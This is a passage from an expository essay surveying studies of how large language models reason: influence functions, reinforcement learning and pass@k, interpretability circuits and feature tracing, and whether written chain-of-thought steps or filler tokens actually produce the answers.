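Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models trained on ordinary text, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 35 billion. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math questions, such as the slope of a line. They then scored 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

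The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which would be far too expensive to do millions of times. Ruis and colleagues instead approximated

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for the log-probability of its answer, and L for its loss on document x. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change as the weights change, and H describes how the total training loss curves. The result estimates how much more probable the answer would be if the document had counted for slightly more in training.

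For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but almost never for the mathematical questions. Some of the mathematical answers did appear elsewhere in the sample, in documents that had little influence. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers differed. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that did so.

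These results held in most cases for both models, and they are good evidence that models don't answer such questions by looking up stored solutions. But the models already got these kinds of questions right at least 80% of the time, and the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data. The results also don't show that a model can apply a procedure from one kind of problem to another. The method is hard to apply to the largest models because scoring all the training documents for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining.

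### Two operations on letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much more sceptical conclusion from a simpler task. They trained models on two operations: the 13-place cipher that McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result.

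The models were right every time on combinations that had appeared in training. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. The models wrote the intermediate steps correctly but gave the right final answer only 0.01% of the time. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

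Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought works only near the training data. They support this with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

B is the largest possible error on a problem, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The theorem guarantees a small error when Δ is small and the model has learned its training examples well. It doesn't show that the error must be large when Δ is large. If no test problem could have appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is more than 2B, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed B. Ye and colleagues' longest problems were also absent from training, yet their model solved most of them.

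The two studies' results probably differ because their training data differed in variety. A model can learn three combinations of operations as separate tasks, without learning that operations can be combined freely, but it can't learn trillions of solution layouts that way. Zhao and colleagues also found that a new combination needed to make up only about 0.015% of further training data for the model to learn it quickly, so the model may have already learned most of what it needed. However, a person who had learned to move a letter to the end could do it twice without more training.

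Zhao and colleagues tested models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and saw similar trends when they further trained two existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. They also describe a Gemini model that correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right. This is progress on the example, but it doesn't test the theory, because leap years are a common subject in training data.

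### Solved at least once

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model already produces, so it may teach the model to solve new problems or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that it solves 2% of the time will almost certainly yield a success in 256 attempts. In practice, researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the number of correct ones, c, and calculate

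pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They then average over the problems. If two of ten attempts are correct, for example, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them include no correct one. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives only 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut gives results that are too low on average.

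Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight model's pass@1 on its training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On similar problems it hadn't trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

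A base model might reach some right answers by luck, so the researchers read its chains of thought for 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one chain was valid. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME when given many attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23.

Later studies have repeated the finding, mostly on small models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all of them when allowed 64 attempts. In a related model, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the format that the scoring program expected. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model with 14 billion weights solved more problems in 64 attempts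 than its trained version did, though the test had only 30 problems.

If training only makes a model favour answers that were already probable, one might get the same benefit without rewards. For instance, if one response is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as probable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers who sampled from a base model this way came close to the results of reinforcement learning on one set of mathematics problems. But this method also strengthens a wrong answer if the model already favours it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two approaches on models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found that rewards for correct answers could help much more.

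### When every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model never solves. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt i receives a score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r̄ is the average reward, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less so. If one of eight attempts is correct, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

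Cai and colleagues got around this by finding problems at the edge of what a model could solve and showing it a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 billion to 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of 538 problems that the base models had failed in 256 attempts. The base models might have solved some of these in another 256 attempts, but that wouldn't explain the rise in the average. Because the worked solutions came from a teacher, the gains can't be credited to rewards alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn to solve new problems by training on a stronger model's chains of thought.

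Partial credit can also help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that a model never solved, so rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers first rewarded programs for each test they passed. Complete solutions were still very rare after this stage, but common enough for the model to learn when only complete solutions were rewarded. The model then suddenly found the right strategy, and its success rate rose from zero to nearly 100%. This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it couldn't do before, at least on one kind of task.

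Longer training may have a similar effect. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and others that found prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. When Du and colleagues trained their own small model for another 2,000 steps, its share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model's reasoning improved, not just its presentation, but this doesn't show that the base model could never have solved the additional problems.

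*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with many rounds of action let a model do better with its best of two attempts than the base model did with its best of 16. The researchers take this as evidence of new ability. But Yue and colleagues' base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 may be too few to show whether the ability is new.

A new ability can also be a new combination of old ones. Here the results conflict:

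- In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills improved each skill, but the improvement often didn't carry over to problems that combined them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if it had already seen examples of two-part chains. Knowing how to solve each part wasn't enough.
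- In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on two-part problems raised a 30-billion-weight model's accuracy on three-part problems from 58.5% to 78.4%.

All three results are compatible with the idea that reinforcement learning can extend a skill a model already has in some form, but is much worse at creating one from nothing. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) supports this with a controlled experiment. Adding a stage of training on suitable data before reinforcement learning improved results on hard, unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computation.

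Even where a base model catches up, it is odd to say that it had the ability all along. A pupil who proves a theorem correctly once in 256 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, hasn't mastered the method. By the measure that Gowers applied to mathematical proofs, 256 attempts can replace only about eight bits of hints, which is too little to write a proof by chance, so the base model must already have much of the skill. But going from succeeding once in 256 attempts to succeeding nearly every time is also a large gain in competence. None of these experiments included the models that solved the open mathematical problems, so it is unclear how much of those models' ability came from reinforcement learning.

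### Worked examples and corrections

Children and students also learn to reason from worked examples, practice and correction. Models have become more like people in this respect, because early language models learned mainly by predicting text, whereas newer ones also try problems and learn from the results. The experiments above have counterparts in the classroom. A pupil who gets every problem wrong learns little from seeing them all marked wrong, so a teacher may demonstrate a few solutions, as Cai and colleagues did, or give partial credit.

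A good teacher tells a pupil which step was wrong and why. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model gets only one number for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. If the answer is right, training reinforces the useless steps along with the useful ones. A pupil can also ask for an explanation and apply it to the next problem, while reinforcement learning typically takes many attempts at many problems.

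Models also need far more text than people do. They train on trillions of words, and someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would take nearly 23,000 years to read one trillion. After pretraining, though, a few worked examples in a prompt can be enough to improve a model's answers on a new task. A pupil who already knows arithmetic may likewise need only a few examples of a new kind of problem, but the pupil reached that point with a tiny fraction of the text.

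Part of the explanation may be that people don't learn from text alone. Children see and handle objects long before they can read, and they may be born with some expectations about how objects behave. Kempt and Lavie discuss an argument by Felin and Holweg that people use causal expectations to rule out impossible events, even those that resemble familiar ones. A language model without sensory experience has to learn these expectations from descriptions, and Kempt and Lavie think this explains some of its failures of common sense.

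*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, rule-governed data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improved their later learning. The paper compares this to infants stacking blocks before they move on to more sophisticated reasoning. The order of learning is similar, but the models practised on symbols, while a child whose tower falls over also learns something about weight and balance. That knowledge matters more for predicting what a real object will do than for proving a theorem.

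## Computations found inside the models

Training experiments show what a network can learn from certain data, but not how the trained network gets from a question to an answer. To find that out, researchers examine its internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token.

### Reading activity and changing it

One method is to read information off a model's internal activity. To test whether a model tracks if a sentence's subject is singular or plural, for example, researchers record its activity for many phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They then train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the recorded activity alone whether the subject was "key" or "keys". If the probe is also accurate on phrases it wasn't trained on, the activity contains the information.

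A model's internal activity may contain information that the model doesn't use, just as a laptop's heat shows how hard the machine is working but plays no part in the calculation. Millière and Buckner therefore call evidence that the information is present merely correlational. Ye and colleagues found this kind of evidence in a small model, whose activity indicated which quantities were needed to solve a word problem.

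The other method is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", which suggests that the model was using it. But erasing can also break something else by accident, so it is more convincing to swap in other activity and predict the new answer. If researchers insert the activity produced by "The key to the cabinet" and the model switches from "are" to "is", accidental damage is an unlikely explanation.

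Researchers call the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour a circuit.

### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a network learns to keep track of variables. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on nothing but short programs like this one:

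- a = 5
- b = 8
- q = b

The network then has to give the value of q, which is 8 because q equals b and b is 8. The first line is irrelevant. The real programs had sixteen such lines before the question, and the chain leading to the answer was one to four lines long. The network had 38 million weights and was trained on 450,000 programs.

For the first 800 training steps, the model was right about 12% of the time, little better than picking one of the ten digits at random. It had learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to give the number on the first line or, in some cases, the second. Copying the first line would give 5 in the example, which is wrong, but long chains in these programs tended to start near the top, so the shortcut often worked. Much later in training, accuracy rose to more than 99.9%, regardless of the answer's position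 or the chain's length.

To find out how the trained network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on a program and on a copy of that program with a different starting number, such as 3 instead of 8. They then replaced the activity at one place in the first run with the activity from the same place in the second. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, that place had been carrying the number.

Repeating this at many places let them follow the number through the network. In the example, the number would start at the 8 on the second line, move to the b at the end of the third line, then to the q in the question, and finally to the position where the network gives its answer. Each move happens in a later layer than the one before.

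The network also has to find the right line to copy from. At the end of each line, its activity holds the value and the name of the variable on the left in separate components. When b appears again on a later line, the attention mechanism can find the place labelled b and copy the value from there, much as a computer looks up an address in memory. Swapping only the value components changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time. One part of the attention mechanism handled both the second and third steps of a chain, so the network hadn't learned a completely separate routine for each step.

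The shortcut survived, however. When the answer was on the first line of a program, the network's earliest layers often still copied it straight to the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the shortcut and overrides it only when necessary. The network can therefore reach a correct answer in either way, and its near-perfect score doesn't show which one it used for a given program.

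The experiments used chains of at most four lines. Each extra step takes place in a later layer, and the network has only twelve layers, so it presumably could not follow a long enough chain. A person could follow a longer chain by working through it on paper, and a language model can also get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps.

### Suppressing the middle term

That network was trained only on the task it was tested on. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a general procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights trained on ordinary text. They gave it unfinished syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it assigned C a higher probability than B.

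The circuit they found works in four stages:

1. Early layers favour B, because "All A are B" has already appeared and the model tends to repeat it.
2. Other parts of the network detect that B has occurred twice.
3. One part of the attention mechanism then makes B less probable.
4. Later parts carry C to the end of the text, where it overtakes B.

To test the circuit, Kim and colleagues switched off parts of the model by replacing each part's output with its average. Switching off the circuit made the model worse, while switching off all the other attention components left its performance intact. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is". So the circuit does not depend on these choices of symbols or wording, at least in syllogisms with no real-world content.

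Kim and colleagues then used real words. For "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", the circuit was again both necessary and sufficient. For "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary, but it alone no longer restored the model's performance. They suggest that other parts of the network, which store knowledge about the world, were interfering.

They measured the interference using

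δ = log(P(C) / P(B)),

which is above zero when the model prefers the right ending. Changing A shouldn't affect δ, since the choice between B and C has nothing to do with A. With letters, changing A made no difference on average. With words, it lowered δ by 0.66 on average, which is enough to cut the ratio of the two probabilities almost in half, though the effect varied a great deal.

This is one way the content effect Lampinen and colleagues found in models could arise. In GPT-2 Medium, learned associations seem to compete with a general procedure, and can help or hinder it. Shea's idea that human concepts support both kinds of computation would allow the same explanation for people, but it doesn't show that human brains contain anything like this circuit.

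The procedure also does not work for every kind of syllogism. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on 15 valid forms, and it scored at least 60% on only four. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. The model scored below 10% on some forms with negative statements.

### Dallas, rabbits and 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a much more capable model, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" without writing any steps. A person might first think of Texas and then of its capital, but the model could have just seen a similar sentence in training.

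Individual units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built an approximate copy of the model, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The copy has 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The researchers traced how the features affected one another in the copy, then tested the resulting explanation on the real model.

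In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, its output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output was "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step. Here too, there was a more direct route, from Dallas to Austin, alongside the longer computation.

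The model also planned ahead when writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the likely last word, but only if the researchers did this at the line break. A network can therefore prepare a word several tokens in advance even though it writes one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

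To add 36 and 59, the model ran two computations in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. A sum in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when prompted to explain its answer, the model generated a description of the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

The model could have learned to describe the school method from texts that explain addition, and learned its own method separately, from having to predict sums. People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer, so this mismatch alone doesn't distinguish models from people. Both methods rely on memorised facts such as 6 + 9 = 15, but carrying works for numbers of any length. The model's method combines a rough estimate with the last digit, which usually isn't enough to determine the digits in between when adding two four-digit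 numbers.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The copy is also imperfect, and it uses the real model's attention patterns without explaining them. The examples show that such computations can occur in a commercial language model, but not how common they are.

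### Who did what to whom

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference requires thoughts with sentence-like parts, which lists of numbers don't obviously have. In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* reported that the Yale linguist Tom McCoy had found evidence of symbolic structure in language models. McCoy compared it to a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots from close up but shows a pattern from further away. The report doesn't name the study, but the description fits *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in August.

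McCoy and colleagues start from what psychologists call the binding problem. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1987, is to multiply the numbers for each word by numbers for its role in the sentence before adding.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying each number for a word by each number for its role gives a small table. For "cats" as subject, the rows are (1, 0) and (2, 0). For "dogs" as object, they are (0, 3) and (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sum for "cats chase dogs" is then (1, 3) and (2, 1), whereas for "dogs chase cats" it is (3, 1) and (1, 2). In general, the representation is

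W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where each fᵢ is a word or other element, rᵢ is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b stretch and shift the result.

Nobody designed language models to use this formula. To test whether they do something similar anyway, McCoy and colleagues adjusted the formula so that its output matched the activity of GPT-OSS-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as closely as possible. They then replaced the model's activity for each problem with the formula's output. On all six tasks, which covered arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and grammar, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of its usual level.

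They also edited single parts of a representation. After the model read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part for "polite" describing the object and added the part for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted response about 90% of the time.

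A network could pass these tests by storing a separate entry for every combination, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". McCoy and colleagues checked for this by leaving some combinations out when they fitted the formula. On every task except arithmetic, the formula still predicted the model's activity for those combinations much better than separate entries would allow. This suggests GPT-OSS usually combines words and roles systematically.

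This is stronger evidence of sentence-like parts than any test score. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require a built-in rule, and McCoy and colleagues studied how the model represents a problem, not the steps it then takes to reach an answer. McCoy and colleagues also had to propose the roles themselves, which is easy for grammar and short sums but would be much harder for a research problem in mathematics.

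The structure is only approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activity at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the real activity and 96% from the formula's tidier version of that activity. They take this as support for the view that neural networks come close to symbolic structure without reaching it. This view falls between two older ones, that neural networks make symbols unnecessary and that successful networks simply implement a symbol system.

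Their finding is also puzzling, because neural networks often fail on new combinations of familiar parts. Zhao and colleagues' models, for example, couldn't move a letter to the end twice after learning to do it once. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build systematic representations only for combinations that appeared in its training. It would then look systematic to anyone who examined it but still fail on new combinations.

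### General procedures and special rules

Shea distinguishes content-specific steps from steps that work for any subject matter. Wu and colleagues' chain-following mechanism is clearly general, since it works for any letter and any digit. Kim and colleagues' circuit is also general, within the few forms of syllogism it can handle. The step from Dallas to Texas is content-specific because it relies on a particular fact about Dallas. The step from Texas to Austin is too, and a defender of the view that models only associate could say that the model simply associates one name with the next. But the model also has to combine the state with the request for a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to amplify the features more, which suggests a procedure that fits some subjects better than others.

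A procedure can be independent of content and still be poor reasoning. Millière and Buckner call the early shortcuts in Wu and colleagues' network "content-bound", but one of them, copying the number on the first line, works the same way for every letter and digit. Its fault is that it relies on where the answer tended to appear in the programs. Shea's distinction therefore has to be used together with one between rules that follow the structure of a problem and rules that merely tend to give the right result.

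A network can also combine many such rules. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could determine the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to flip a piece, the model chose moves that were legal in the altered position. But later work, which Millière and Buckner describe, suggests that the model works out the position using a large "bag of heuristics", local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent procedure.

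Models seem to need a certain size to develop general rules, though larger models don't simply replace special rules with general ones. Kim and colleagues found a stable circuit in the 410-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of open research models, but not in the versions with 70 million and 160 million weights. Wu and colleagues cite work that found a general way of linking things to their properties in every sufficiently large Pythia and Llama model.

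Beyond that point, the results are mixed. The Pythia model with 410 million weights correctly completed 99% of the syllogisms that used letters, while the version with 1 billion completed 30%. The largest GPT-2 model did worse with letters than smaller versions but better with words, and more parts of the network contributed to its answers. Kim and colleagues suspect that world knowledge interferes more as models grow. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model of about the same size, scored 100% with letters and 90% when the premises were false, so training matters as well as size.

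McCoy and colleagues found role-based structure in seven models, from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) to Gemma 3 (27 billion). They didn't measure whether bigger models rely on it more. These studies don't include the models that solved open mathematical problems, so they can't show whether the balance between general procedures and special rules has shifted in the newest systems.

### The missing half of the comparison

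To say that a model reasons by a human process, we also need to know what the human process is. Kim and colleagues write that human experts would work through a syllogism by applying abstract rules, and that their circuit works differently. But applying abstract rules is the method in a logic textbook, and the processing of "All A are B" in an expert's brain might also involve favouring a wrong answer and then suppressing it.

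Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) observe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that some of the strongest evidence for symbols in the human mind has been behavioural, such as how people combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly. Similar behaviour in a model does not establish which mechanism produced it, and the same should hold for people.

Brain scans provide mostly the weaker kind of evidence, because they record activity without changing it. Researchers can stimulate a region of the brain or study people with brain injuries, but they can't replace a person's thought of Texas with a thought of California and see whether the person says "Sacramento". A scan also averages over very large numbers of neurons, whereas researchers can read the exact value of every number in a language model.

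Evidence from the available comparisons is mixed. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), the cognitive scientist David Badre, who wasn't involved in the research, says the results suggest that the networks are "relying on similar underlying computations" to human decision makers. Another outside researcher says such work is valuable because it tests whether a model's specific behaviours match people's better than rival computational models do. A close match makes a shared computation more plausible, but different computations can produce the same behaviour.

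According to Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, a brain-imaging study published in eLife suggests instead that people and language models organise meaning differently when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". McCoy and colleagues found this kind of structure in models. Both results could be right, since a brain and a model might each record who bit whom but arrange the information differently.

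McCoy and colleagues think the brain might also multiply words by roles. They point out that language models' activity can predict brain responses to language fairly well, and that their formula can predict that activity. But the two lines of research used different sentences, and a good match at each step doesn't guarantee one between the formula and the brain. They say their results support no strong claims about human thought until someone looks for the same structure in brain recordings, although the headline described chatbots that "reason" like humans.

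## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added 36 and 59, but it gave that description after the answer, so it couldn't have affected the sum. A reasoning model writes its steps first, and they become part of the text from which it computes the answer. These steps might help regardless of their meaning, by giving the model more computation. Steps that affect the answer can still leave out what decided it, as when a pupil looks at the answer key and then writes a correct calculation that leads to that answer.

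Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that models get better results when they write out steps, that the text may not accurately reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed. The evidence for these claims comes from different experiments, many on models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Odd or even

Suppose the task is to say whether the string 1 0 1 1 0 contains an odd number of ones. A person can go through it bit by bit, writing 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even. If xᵢ is the i-th bit and pᵢ is the i-th digit the person writes, starting from p₀ = 0, then

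pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

For this string the person writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The last digit is 1, so the number of ones is odd.

A language model that answers immediately can't follow this method on a long string. Each layer processes the whole string at once but can use only the results of earlier layers, so a network with 60 layers can carry out a chain of only about 60 dependent steps. If the model writes down the digit after each step, each run of the network needs to make only one update, using the last digit written and the next bit. A string of a thousand bits then gets a thousand runs.

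Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add for an input of length n. If the number of steps grows as fast as log n, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the model can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass through the input, including the odd-or-even method, which needs two states. If the number of steps can grow as fast as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, it can carry out any computation, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). In the proofs, the model writes down each action of an imaginary computer and works out the computer's current state from that text.

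The odd-or-even task shows how steps help, but not that a model needs them. A network could count all the ones at once and check whether the total is odd, which takes only a fixed number of layers. A better example is a row of five cups that someone keeps rearranging. The final order depends on the order of the moves, so counting them isn't enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that a transformer that answers at once is widely believed to be unable to solve such problems when the sequence is long enough, whatever its weights. A transformer can solve them if it writes a step for each move.

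The difficulty with the odd-or-even problem is learning to solve it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) considers a harder version in which only some of the bits count and the model has to discover which. The usual kind of training can't teach this in a reasonable number of updates if it supplies only final answers. If it also supplies the correct intermediate results, one update to the weights is enough in the paper's simplified setting. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives an upper limit on a trained model's error for the ordinary version. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the string when the model answers at once, but only in proportion to the length when it writes steps. The actual error could be well below the limit in both cases.

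These theorems are about idealised transformers, and the ones about what a transformer can compute show only that suitable weights exist, not that any commercial model has them. They do explain why writing can help, and the reason also applies to a person with a pencil. In the cups example, the text has to carry information from one step to the next, but it doesn't have to be readable. A model could just as well write "cat" for odd and "dog" for even.

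### Dots in place of words

Wei and colleagues had a model write dots instead of steps in 2022, and the dots didn't help. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman asked in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) whether a model could learn to use them. Each dot gives the network another place to compute. But every dot is the same, so the text carries no results forward, and the number of layers doesn't change. Dots can therefore help with many small calculations side by side, but not with a long chain like the one for the cups.

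The researchers chose a problem that splits up in this way. The model gets a list of numbers and has to determine whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For example, 27, 45 and 48 do, because 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 and 7 + 5 + 8 = 20. Each dot can handle one pair of numbers, and a later layer can check for a third number that completes the triple.

A model with 34 million weights solved every test problem involving lists of 12 three-digit numbers when it had dots. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, despite training five times as long. To check whether the model used the dots, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the usual number.

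The model learned to use dots only when half its training examples contained worked solutions made up of independent parts. Training on dots alone left it no better than a model without them, and so did training with worked solutions whose steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people write them. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did no better on ordinary questions with dots than without them.

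Some later models can use dots without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), on questions such as "If a is 51 and d is 2a − 21, what is 3d − 79?" The models had to answer immediately, with or without a row of dots after the question. Dots raised V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. On a simpler task, counting or reciting the alphabet worked as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked parts, so the effect isn't confined to small or open models. However, a Qwen model with 480 billion weights gained a little on a spelling task and nothing on sums.

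The researchers examined the dots by translating the network's activity there, at each layer, into the token it made most likely. Intermediate results, such as 81 for d in the example, appeared along the row of dots. The researchers then copied the activity at the dots from one problem into another. This changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, usually to a wrong number. It produced the answer to the problem they had copied from only 6% of the time. The model evidently used the dots, but less cleanly than a person uses a note.

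When V3 wrote its steps in words and numbers instead, each intermediate result appeared in its activity just before the point where the model wrote it, so the written steps followed the computation closely on this task. The researchers had given the model examples in a fixed format, so its steps may have been tidier than a reasoning model's usual ones.

Modern models solve such equations more easily while reciting the alphabet, whereas a person would probably find it harder. Earlier models didn't show this difference from people.

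### Another maze's working

Dots have no meaning, but they aren't misleading either. Kambhampati's group tested text that looks like reasoning and is about the wrong problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The training examples included the working of a standard search method called A*, which gives each square the score

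f = g + h.

Here g is the number of moves taken to reach the square, and h is the number of rows plus the number of columns between it and the goal. A square reached in 7 moves that is 3 columns and 5 rows from the goal scores 7 + 3 + 5 = 15. The method always explores the square with the lowest score next, and the working lists every square the method considers. A program can check each line of this working, but no program can do that for a chain of thought in English.

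The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. A model trained only on mazes and their paths solved 10.0% of new mazes. A second, whose examples also included the correct working, solved 79.9%. For a third, the researchers shuffled the working so that each maze came with the search from a different maze. This model solved 83.3%, though none of the working it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving.

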